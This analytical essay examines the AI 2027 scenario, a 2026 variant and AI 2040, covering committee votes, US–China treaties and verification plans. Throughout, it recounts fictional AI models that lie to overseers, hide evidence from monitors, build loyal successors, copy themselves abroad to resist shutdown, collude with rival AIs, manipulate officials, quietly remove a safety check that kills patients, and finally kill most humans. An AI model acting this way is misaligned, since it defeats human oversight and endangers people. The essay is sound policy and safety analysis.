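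The summary that the AI Futures Project published with AI 2027 makes the evidence sound stronger than it is in the full story. In the summary, researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose it. In the full story, they can prove the lies only after the committee has voted to slow down, so its ten members have to vote based on evidence that the summary itself calls "speculative but frightening".

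The main argument against slowing down is that DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. In October, DeepCent should be roughly where OpenBrain was in August, when OpenBrain's best model was Agent-3, so going back to Agent-3 would immediately erase the lead. The executives say that only sabotage of the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or a last-minute treaty could prevent this, and that both are extreme and unlikely.

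Before the committee vote in AI 2027, nobody mentions the plan that the White House drew up in August for this situation. OpenBrain already has twice DeepCent's compute, and under the plan the Defense Production Act could raise that to five times. If the two companies' models were equally good, the extra compute would matter a great deal, since AI systems now do most of the research on both sides. The president does use the Act in the slowdown ending, so Kokotajlo and colleagues clearly consider it possible.

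DeepCent's next systems would probably be misaligned too, because it has relied on a stolen American model and stolen American methods and is in just as much of a hurry. If so, falling behind would mean that a Chinese AI escaped control instead of an American one. OpenBrain's executives fear that China would dominate instead, but that also assumes China would control whatever it built. A Chinese AI escaping control would still be a disaster for the United States and a good reason to want a treaty, but it is a poor reason to keep running Agent-4.

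The chief executive claims to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. The company's own experiments have just shown that more training of this kind might not remove misalignment and could leave it undetected, but the compromise sounds reasonable to anyone who thinks the evidence is uncertain.

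### Six votes to four

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two members changing their votes would therefore switch the story from one ending to the other. If only one changed, the vote would be tied, and the story has no rule for breaking a tie.

Nothing in the common path explains why those two members would vote differently. The AI Futures Project says immense public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment led to the vote to slow down, but both are present in October whichever way the vote goes. It gives no reason for the vote to continue, adding only that OpenBrain's leaders were too easily convinced that a few quick fixes had worked. The summary does contain one possible reason, that the company leaders and senior defense officials who decide would lose a lot of power if they slowed down,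 but this is also true in both endings.

Small influences can greatly change the likely result of such a vote. If each of the ten members independently has a 50% chance of voting to slow down, at least six do so 38% of the time. The slowdown wins 63% of the time if each member's chance rises to 60%, and only 17% of the time if it falls to 40%. Real members would also influence one another, so one persuasive briefing could move several votes at once.

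The choice of members could matter as much as the arguments. AI 2027 does not name the ten or say how many come from the government. If five were executives who voted with their chief, they would need only one official to win a 6–4 vote for the race, while their opponents would need every official and one executive. The White House would then have largely decided the vote when it chose its members, perhaps without realizing it. An official from the AI Safety Institute might understand the evidence from the probes much better than one who runs cyber operations and wants to use Agent-4 for them.

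The close committee vote in AI 2027 is a reasonable way to write about a decision that could go either way, and some historical decisions have been this close. It also keeps everything else equal, so readers can see what the decision alone changes. But it is little help in predicting how a real government would react, because the story leaves the outcome to chance at the step where a prediction would be most useful.

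Changing some of the conditions that Kokotajlo and colleagues set earlier would make one vote much more likely than the other. With a lead of a year, the case for racing would be much weaker. If the best models still reasoned in mostly honest English, researchers could read their plans, and the committee might have something close to proof. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this would make their story considerably more optimistic. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the number of leading companies, giving OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it. A committee that oversees one company could not slow all three.

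At a real committee meeting, at least one person might already know what could follow from the chief executive's compromise. Vice President JD Vance, who could attend, has read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

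## The two endings of AI 2027 and a 2026 variant

### The race ending

When the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain announces new safety measures, which amount to editing the Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and retraining Agent-4 a little. The warning signs disappear, and the company's leaders persuade themselves that the problem is gone. Agent-4 is still misaligned and is now more careful. Its main job is to design the next model, Agent-5, which it builds to protect Agent-4 and gather power for it.

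From then on, the committee relies on evidence that the AI controls. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-5 has access to the company's email and chat messages, works out what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure none appears. Older models still monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 cannot keep up and Agent-4 is cooperating with it. *AI 2027* does not assume that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still be plausible if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing has gone wrong since, and China is close behind.

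That same month, the president makes his most important decision, whether to sign a treaty with China to pause AI development. DeepCent is now three months behind, and China's leader fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government. Chinese researchers have also frightened him with their own case that AI may be misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for the treaty, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why the United States should stop when it is winning, and he decides to continue the race.

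This refusal is a second branch point, although the story covers it in only a few lines. In October, the main argument against slowing down was that China would catch up, and a treaty that also stopped China would address that concern. The president could reasonably doubt that China would keep its word, but the story does not give that as his reason. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to offer China a deal once the United States was clearly winning, but this president treats winning as a reason to refuse one.

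By December, about two months after the vote, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress have direct access to Agent-5, and almost all of them talk to it for hours a day. It gives them excellent advice, trades favors among them and plays down arguments that would limit its own power. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

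In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons and promises better ones within months. Senior officers put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments waive their usual rules in special economic zones, where AI-run factories produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. Meanwhile, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, secretly agree to support each other against the humans.

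In 2029, the two countries sign an arms deal. Each replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish, and international monitors check that the old chips are gone. But Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In this ending, US officials approve every step leading up to this, including the new weapons, the factory zones and the treaty, so the AIs never have to defeat the government in a fight.

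### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes the other way, it locks Agent-4's shared memory instead of shutting the model down at once, because several members still want to press ahead. Half a million copies had used that memory to exchange thoughts. They must now write to one another in English, and weaker models can read all of it. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers to join the ten or so experienced ones who knew about Agent-4.

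The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its work. The copies cannot agree on a story and contradict one another. Agent-4 turns out to have largely worked out how to read a model's internal workings, and to have hidden this so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. This discovery finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. *AI 2027* notes in an aside that most people would have needed far less evidence.

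OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Its training still rewards much the same things, so Safer-1 is misaligned too, but the researchers would soon notice any plot. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times faster, while Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster, so each month OpenBrain loses about four years of progress at the old human pace.

The president makes up for this with other companies' computers. In November, he negotiates with the heads of OpenBrain's American rivals, who distrust OpenBrain's safety record and want to keep some power. They agree to support soft nationalization in return for a place in the project. He then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the five leading rivals' AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, as officials had planned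 in August. The remaining American compute is in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure.

The Act works this smoothly because the rivals' leaders cooperate. They do not sue, and they accept token payments for their compute. *AI 2027 Response*, an essay that disputes several of the scenario's assumptions, argues that companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would still be important and that their political influence would complicate nationalization. The executives also get something from the bargain that their shareholders do not. The shareholders would receive only the token payments, so they would have good reason to sue. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, said that the team does not predict full nationalization. But closing five companies' most valuable projects comes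 close to it.

The merged project has a larger committee, with five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Changes to the Spec require the full committee's approval. Some members are already fantasizing about taking over the world, but members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard for any of them to use it to plot against the rest.

By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead, and its models are about as capable as DeepCent's. But OpenBrain has five times as much compute, so China expects to fall behind for good and considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. A general shutdown of chips would be the easiest measure to verify, but it would be extremely costly. Monitoring devices attached to the chips would let both countries keep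 using them, and engineers believe the devices could work if each side helped design and install the other's. But neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that the devices would detect cheating. The talks fail, and Washington tightens its export controls instead.

### A slowdown of four months

In January 2028, OpenBrain finishes Safer-2, which is aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the detour has delayed it by about three months. In February, Safer-3 speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for the Chinese model, and American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%. Safer-3 gives the president three options: hold back and let China win, race hard, or make a deal that would reduce the risk of war and leave more time for caution. He chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose." If China goes to war, he expects to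 reach a deal before the conflict turns nuclear.

Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with Safer-4, four months later than in the race ending. The researchers are not sure it is aligned, since AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument for its safety. Some beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. People who gave that reason for continuing were outvoted in October, but this time there is no vote.

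In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the government still races China. It slows down once, for a few months, to replace a model it cannot trust, then spends the next half year trying to win. It also uses the Defense Production Act to that end. Closing the rivals' projects leaves OpenBrain with no American competitors, but it uses the extra compute to regain its lead over China.

In July 2028, the AIs arrange a settlement with China. DeepCent-2, China's new model, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. The two agree to divide the resources of space, with the larger share going to Safer-4. DeepCent-2 gets a few percent more in return for letting Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. They hide this deal in a public peace treaty, to be enforced by a jointly designed AI, again called Consensus-1. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 lies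 to Beijing. In 2030, China's own AIs help protesters bring down its government, and the United States comes to dominate a world government.

The public sees much the same treaty in both endings of AI 2027, with a joint successor, new chips and international monitoring. Neither ordinary Americans nor the Chinese government could tell which ending they were in. The endings differ in whether one of the two AIs negotiating the treaty is loyal to Americans. That depends on whether OpenBrain's researchers find a training method that works, and the October vote only gives them time to look for one.

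The slowdown ending also leaves power with the committee. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the scenario's endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which is slightly harsher than the text. In the scenario, the committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028 and gives both parties equal help from the AI, partly because members fear that someone would expose them if they did not. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible that control later passes to Congress and the public, and equally plausible that the committee keeps it indefinitely.

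### Could it happen this way?

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending to show what they thought was most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. They describe the result as muddling through with luck, rude awakenings, intense technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles, and call its technical assumptions optimistic. They do not recommend it as a plan.

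Max Harms wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Harms writes that the race ending "looks far more true to me than the Slowdown future", and most of the doubts about the slowdown concern how people would act. Harms argues that presidents are used to managing humans, so they would respond to misalignment by asking for better oversight when they should be asking for a different kind of mind. Harms holds this view loosely, since engineers such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman might influence the president.

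Harms also expects that a country that rolled back its models would be overtaken, and that both countries would cheat on any agreement. Even if both paused, in Harms's view, people who wanted faster progress would take the models elsewhere, so only a worldwide halt would work. Instead of the ending's calm election, Harms expects Donald Trump to seek a third term and the resulting split to destroy the cooperation the ending depends on.

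The essay for MIRI also objects to the step from Safer-1 to Safer-2. Harms approves of making the model think in English but warns against selecting hard for models that seem safe. To get Safer-2, the researchers try many training methods, read what the resulting models are thinking and keep a method whose results match the Spec. They avoid training the thoughts to look good, because that would directly teach a model to hide its plans. But a method that produced well-hidden bad goals would also pass their check, and they would be more likely to pick one as they tried more methods. The whole ending depends on this step, and the story allows about two months for it.

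Harms's best-known objection is that Agent-4 would not wait for the committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that Agent-4 has no reason to escape its datacenter, since it will gain more trust and power by continuing to look aligned. Harms answers that the slowdown ending gives it a reason, because Agent-4 will have read the published scenario and will know that a committee might shut it down. It would probably copy itself elsewhere and prepare measures that take effect if OpenBrain switches it off. After a shutdown, it could campaign for legal personhood, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might host it in exchange for its help.

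Kokotajlo's team first replied that escaping was the greater risk. If OpenBrain caught Agent-4 trying to escape, it would crack down much harder than if it caught the model only lying about research. An escaped copy would also have little compute and would fall behind other AIs. The team added that nothing like this had happened in its tabletop exercises, though it allowed that the players might have lacked imagination. In comments that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, Kokotajlo conceded that having Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" was a flaw, and said that the model would probably find some way to resist.

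The concession weakens the slowdown ending more than the race ending, because in the race ending Agent-4 gets what it wants by staying. It also means that if Agent-4 has already placed a copy abroad by the October vote, the committee can only decide whether the United States keeps using the model. A government that reacts a month too late may then give up its best AI and still have to deal with the escaped copy.

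### When the AI fights back

The AI Futures Project attached those comments to *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a story in which Agent-4 does resist shutdown. The other main change is a closer race, with OpenBrain's two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind. The story also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important, so the closer race alone cannot explain the story's better outcome for humans.

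With rivals so near, the companies need revenue and release powerful models early. By June 2027, a hospital network has used NeuroMorph's model to update its drug-dispensing software. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Its records show that it had identified the risk and did not tell the engineers. Protests follow in several states. The White House places more federal staff at every leading company. Congress requires the companies to give their best models to the Department of Energy for security testing and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Congress issues subpoenas and approves a few payments for displaced workers.

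A commenter on the story doubted this trigger, arguing that people would forget a hospital accident within days and that it might take about 10,000 deaths to shift opinion so far. The objection has some force against the accident alone, but in the story the deaths come on top of a jump in unemployment and months of anger about AI.

In September, Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain may shut it down. It plays a large part in the company's cybersecurity, so it lets the next Chinese theft succeed and hides the traces. By early October, DeepCent has a full copy of Agent-4, and DeepCent's own misaligned model has secretly joined forces with it. The public learns only on October 10 that Agent-4 may be misaligned. Elaris and NeuroMorph respond by merging.

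The president orders the two leading models, Agent-4 and Elaris's Elara-3, to test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. Agent-4 has removed the most damaging evidence from its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the results are ambiguous. The White House still decides it cannot keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the president orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4. He acts on weaker evidence than OpenBrain's leaders required in the slowdown ending. If Harms is right about how presidents think, this is one of the least likely moments in the story. But this president can fall back on Elara-3, the weaker model, which Elaris can keep running under strict controls.

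The order works only at OpenBrain. Agent-4 has already taught DeepCent's model enough to put China ahead for the first time. Chinese officials are also uneasy about Agent-4 and freeze it, but it has already copied itself to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world. In early November, the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, a rival with a safer model. Elaris devotes 20% of its compute to alignment and control.

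On November 5, Agent-4 publishes itself on the internet. It writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to work for them. The US government responds with three measures:

- It threatens any government that runs Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats.
- It offers 15% of the country's AI compute to other nations, with access to Elara-3, if they let American inspectors check their large datacenters for Agent-4.
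- It gives its closest allies seats on a new oversight committee, with votes on the highest-stakes decisions.

The closest allies quickly accept the American compute, and a number of other countries also take it. More than a dozen, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, refuse and begin using Agent-4. They reason that borrowed American computers would leave them dependent on Washington, while Agent-4 would be their own. Agent-4 gains access to their weapons, either because they hand it control or by hacking in. Most other countries are spectators in *AI 2027*, but in this variant their reactions determine how much the American shutdown achieves.

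On December 4, Iranian drones strike an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has narrowly regained its lead, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, as the president does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Elara-3 persuades them not to, arguing that the AIs behind the threats do not fear retaliation as human leaders do. The United States responds only by destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure.

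The hostile AIs put their chance of taking over at only about 10%, so they offer Elara-3 a bargain. The Chinese model will get 50% of the resources of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. The White House knows and accepts the terms. The public learns only of an arms control treaty, signed before the year ends by the United States, China and the few other countries with enough compute to threaten a pause.

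This treaty slows AI much more than the October vote does in *AI 2027*. From January 2028, the signatories switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between most of the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model. The economy suffers badly, and some people fear it will collapse. New chips that can run only the AI that enforces the treaty, another Consensus-1, gradually replace the old ones. By the end of 2028, a speed limit has replaced the ban on AI development. The plan works only because researchers had already developed ways to check what datacenters were doing.

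The government pauses more because of the threat of war than because officials are alarmed about misalignment. The shutdown order shows that it will accept a setback to get rid of a dangerous model, but it keeps racing for another month and stops only under nuclear threats and on the advice of its own AI. If it rejected that advice, the United States would be back in a race, with hostile AIs inside other countries' armed forces.

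The author thinks the closer race mattered mainly because companies released their models sooner, which alerted the public, and because having more developers made it more likely that one would succeed at alignment. The extra pressure to cut corners mattered less, since OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in *AI 2027*. That holds for OpenBrain, but in the new story the same pressure leads NeuroMorph to release the model that kills the patients.

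Kokotajlo found the rush of crises followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in his tabletop exercises. He could also imagine the United States racing on and winning, or a third world war. The author thinks it plausible that the treaty collapses and the AIs then try to take over, but wrote the version in which the treaty holds, largely because it was easier to model.

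## AI 2040: five plans for the US response

In both endings of *AI 2027* and in its 2026 variant, the United States and China sign a treaty only after their AIs have become powerful enough to arrange it for them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), human leaders negotiate one in 2029, before AI has taken over AI research. That treaty delays superintelligence from around 2030 to 2040.

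The story branches in 2029, when a new president has to choose among five responses. Plan A is a deal with China to slow down together. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI program to gain time. Plan C uses part of the American lead to work on safety, Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, and Plan S stops the development of more advanced AI. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, published an earlier version of the lettered plans in 2025.

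The group recommends Plan A but does not expect governments to adopt it, and five of the authors put the chance at between 3% and 15%. The group does predict what would happen if governments adopted it. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while every other country behaves as it really would, including by trying to thwart the Americans. The group therefore assumes that Washington proposes the deal, but forecasts that Beijing would accept it.

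This rule is harder to apply to later years, when American regulators and voters also keep choosing well. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, objected that readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which were included for realism. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that many other readers had the same trouble. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

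### From the 2028 election to the choice

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, retells the years before the choice. In 2027, AI agents work alongside people across the American economy, and Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028, the datacenters under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. Officials also go through several "Mythos moments", a term Astral Codex Ten takes from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that provoked a White House response in 2026. The officials become convinced that the situation is out of control, but their analysts keep telling them that China will pull ahead if the United States slows down alone.

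A strong government response is easier to believe in *AI 2040* than in *AI 2027*, because voters have two years of visible disruption and an election in which to react. In *AI 2027*, about 250 insiders know what the best model can do, and a committee of ten votes on it.

That depends on the election coming in time. Larsen chose 2030 as the year in which AI would fully automate AI research because he saw roughly even odds of it happening by then. Kokotajlo expects it sooner. In September 2026, he told a US Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, Hamamoto reports. If that happened, the outgoing administration would make the critical decisions, and it would probably be too late for Plan A when the new president took office.

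### Plans D, C, B and S

In Plan D, Washington does very little. The president promises light regulation, the companies brief officials and publish long reports on their models, and the policy toward China is to reach superintelligence first. In early 2030, AI becomes able to replace the companies' programmers, which makes research on AI software five times as fast as in 2026. The speedup reaches 25 times in mid-2030 and 2,000 times near the end of the year, and superintelligence follows in early 2031. *AI 2040* then refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*.

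In Plan C, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea press for an international deal. The deal fails because China insists on checking American compliance itself and Washington will not let Chinese inspectors into American datacenters. The leading company reluctantly pauses, its competitors catch up, and the companies persuade the president that they can spend 20% of their compute on safety and still stay ahead of China. The story then continues as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* also describes a stronger version, C+, in which domestic regulation slows the companies by at least two months.

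Plan B resembles Aschenbrenner's Project. The president merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the main American companies into one project under presidential control, and offers AI to countries that join a US-led coalition. Other governments ask how they can check what the Americans are doing and get no satisfactory answer. Cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage. By 2031, the president's advisers are pushing for one of two bad options, handing control to the AIs or moving toward war. AI 2040 suggests that a well-run Plan B might gain more time than Plan C, but raises the concern that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

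In Plan S, the president seeks a worldwide halt, and China agrees. Governments track most AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. Existing models keep running, and people can use them about twice as much because the chips once used for training are now available. Covert projects appear everywhere, but AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower. AI 2040 says Plan S might be better than Plan A, but recommends against it mainly because it expects the halt to collapse within a decade or so into another race that starts with less safety research done.

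Hamamoto also gives the main estimates from *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement by AI 2040 co-author Eli Lifland. Each estimate is conditional on the US government attempting the plan from early 2029. The time in the table runs from the first AI that can replace a company's programmers to the first that could take over from humans.

| Plan | What Washington does | Time bought | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
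|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each can verify, and makes companies publish their research | About 6 years | 72% |
| B | Sabotages China's program and spends the longer lead on safety | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks alone | 50% |
| C+ | Slows American companies through regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% |
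| D | Lets the companies race while they spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | About 1 year | 25% |
| S | Halts more advanced AI for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. His estimates also seem to depend on more than time. Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than Plan D but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Adding physical attacks to Plan B provides another year but doesn't change his estimate of that chance. Lifland probably assumes that a company willing to give up any of its lead would also take safety more seriously in other ways.

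The authors disagree about how much Plan A would improve on Plan D. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D at 10%, and Greenblatt puts it at 55%. The authors' estimates for Plan A range from 70% to 81%, so it would add at least 60 points on Kokotajlo's view but at most 26 on Greenblatt's. Someone who shared Greenblatt's view and thought a deal with China had major drawbacks could reasonably accept a plan with a lower chance of avoiding a takeover.

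Political will means how much governments and companies will sacrifice to reduce AI risk. Plan D needs almost none. Plan C needs one company to let its rivals catch up, and C+ needs the government to impose that sacrifice on the whole industry. Plan A requires the president to admit Chinese inspectors, stop new training runs and make companies publish their most valuable secrets. Plan S requires most of that and also gives up the economic growth. Plan B is hard to rank because a government may run a serious risk of war out of hostility to China, with little concern about misalignment.

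### The agreement of 2029

The branch begins when the president declares that the race to superintelligence must end and proposes that the United States and China regulate AI together. In the story, China's leaders already worry about unemployment, unrest and an AI that nobody controls. They also fear what the United States would do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Astral Codex Ten adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for China.

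The two governments do not trust each other, so AI 2040 designs the deal to work even if each expects the other to cheat. The deal relies on AI chips being hard to hide. A handful of companies design them, a few factories make them, and most of them sit in huge datacenters that use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

In the first year, the governments use methods that are crude but easy to check:

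- Owners of large datacenters and their suppliers publicly declare what they have bought and sold, starting with companies that bought chips equal to more than 10,000 H100s, worth about $100 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit of compute.
- Within a year, inspectors account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100s.
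- Records fail to show where about 1% of the chips went. Analysts find half of these in datacenters visible in satellite images, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.
- All new training stops. Companies may keep running existing models, and each country fits the other's datacenters with devices that would reveal training.

By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute. Alexander puts the figure at 1.5%. Most other countries join, and the members become known as the Consortium.

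The talks in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* failed partly because neither government trusted the monitoring devices to detect cheating. In this plan, the pause begins before better devices are ready, and the governments use it to build them. Alexander expects this to take one or two years. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's side estimated the cost at a few billion dollars for the initial hardware, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new datacenter. If that is right, the plan's main difficulty is political, since both governments could easily afford the equipment.

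### Public research and hostage datacenters

Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. First, the Consortium slows down whenever it needs time to be confident that a model is safe. Both countries apply the same ceiling on capability and raise it together. Second, companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. Outside researchers can then spot a dangerous method or a hidden loyalty, such as a model secretly favoring its maker's chief executive.

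Third, the technology spreads as dozens of companies in many countries catch up, so no government or company has a monopoly on the best AI. Publication also gives companies less reason to race, because rivals can copy any new algorithm. In response to AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, one reader doubted that this would be enough, since a company can profit from being first even if others copy it later. Another replied that co-author Romeo Dean had conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

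The fourth principle is that progress should be reversible. The Consortium prefers to improve AI by adding compute, because governments can shut down a datacenter but nobody can recall an algorithm once it is public. But the added compute makes a failed deal more dangerous. The 2029 inventory implies that the world has about 280 million H100s' worth of compute that year, and by 2034 it has 60 billion, more than 200 times as much. If the deal collapsed in 2034, companies would resume the race with all of it, and the move to superintelligence would be much faster than if nobody had paused.

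AI 2040 proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, a version of nuclear deterrence with datacenters as the targets. In one method, China builds its new datacenters in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where each country can easily reach the other's. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese datacenters, and China would destroy them first. The United States would likewise destroy its datacenters in Mongolia before China could seize them. In the other method, each country holds kill switches for the other's datacenters. Both methods would destroy hardware but kill few or no people, and would leave both countries with roughly the compute they had before the deal.

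Change in the 2030s is still very fast by ordinary standards. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and the government pays every adult a dividend from fees on compute and robots. In 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the ceiling on AI capability. Companies use these AIs for alignment research while other AIs, trained separately, watch for sabotage. By 2040, researchers trust the AIs enough to give them real authority, and development toward superintelligence resumes.

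Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares the plan to Russian roulette. He thinks every alternative is worse.

### How the deal could break down

The supplement *Deal Decline* estimates the risk that the agreement collapses. Even a small yearly risk adds up over the life of the plan. If, for illustration, the agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, a deal signed in 2029 would have about a 74% chance of lasting until the 2035 pause and a 57% chance of lasting until 2040.

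Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons for not slowing down too much. The most important is that treaties tend not to last. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, someone may be training a dangerous AI on chips inspectors never found. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors will have too many places to search.

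The deal could also fail without anyone cheating. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress toward an AI that keeps learning while it works. Such an AI would be very valuable, but safety tests would be unreliable because it could gain new abilities after passing them. Chinese regulators want to allow it, and American regulators want to ban it. The president and Xi Jinping argue, bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

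The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites this episode as evidence that half of the agreement is missing. *AI 2040* describes in detail how the two countries would detect a dangerous project and destroy each other's datacenters, but it gives no procedure for settling a dispute before it reaches that point. The critic doubts that either government would sign such a deal, and asks whether the plan is to hold a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

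One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that even without one, public research and the threat to compute would be better than the current situation. This is a fair defense of the recommendation, but it gives less support to the prediction that two leaders who settle each dispute by threats would keep reaching safe decisions for ten years.

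The threat itself may be unstable. Radar can warn a government of incoming missiles, but a government that suspected a dangerous training run might have only a panel of divided experts to consult. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a country whose economy depended less on AI might destroy both sides' datacenters to gain ground. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that an easily reached datacenter invites preemption, seizure or hasty destruction after a false alarm, and that *AI 2040* treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places on a map. Mowshowitz thinks Canada might well accept if the money were good enough, but that does not address the risk of false alarms.

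Some readers would prefer a halt that still works if the deal collapses. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying the most advanced chip factories, the machines that equip them and many existing chips. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, so a new race would start slowly. The group replied that governments willing to carry out Plan A might well be willing to do this too, and that it could be as good as Plan A or better. But it worried that a hidden project would matter more in a world with very little compute.

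### Cheating, and conduct that nobody can measure

Hidden chips would matter more under a halt. If China concealed 1% of the world's compute in 2029, about 2.8 million H100s, those chips would be only about one part in 21,000 of the world's total by 2034 under Plan A. Under Plan S, the total would hardly grow, so the hidden share would stay at about 1%. The comparison becomes less reassuring after 2035, when the open projects stop at the level of human experts and a covert project could continue.

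The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project has less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win, so it would not be worth attempting. A reader replied that China might try anyway, because joining the deal slows the United States even if the covert project fails. But this explains why China might sign more than why it would cheat, since China would get that benefit by complying and would risk losing it by cheating. A stronger worry is that Chinese leaders could consider a 10% chance of dominance worth the risk, especially if they expected the Americans to be cheating too.

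Counting chips also does not show whether people are following the rules. A second reader pointed out that an audit can check only what a company reports, and a company can shape its reports. A commenter on the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a training method, which India's lenient regulator approves. The American regulator has 200 staff and a pile of unrelated complaints. By the time its talks with the Indian regulator get anywhere, the Europeans and two American companies have probably copied the method. A few months later, in the middle of a war, the president hears that the method may make models more deceptive. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way.

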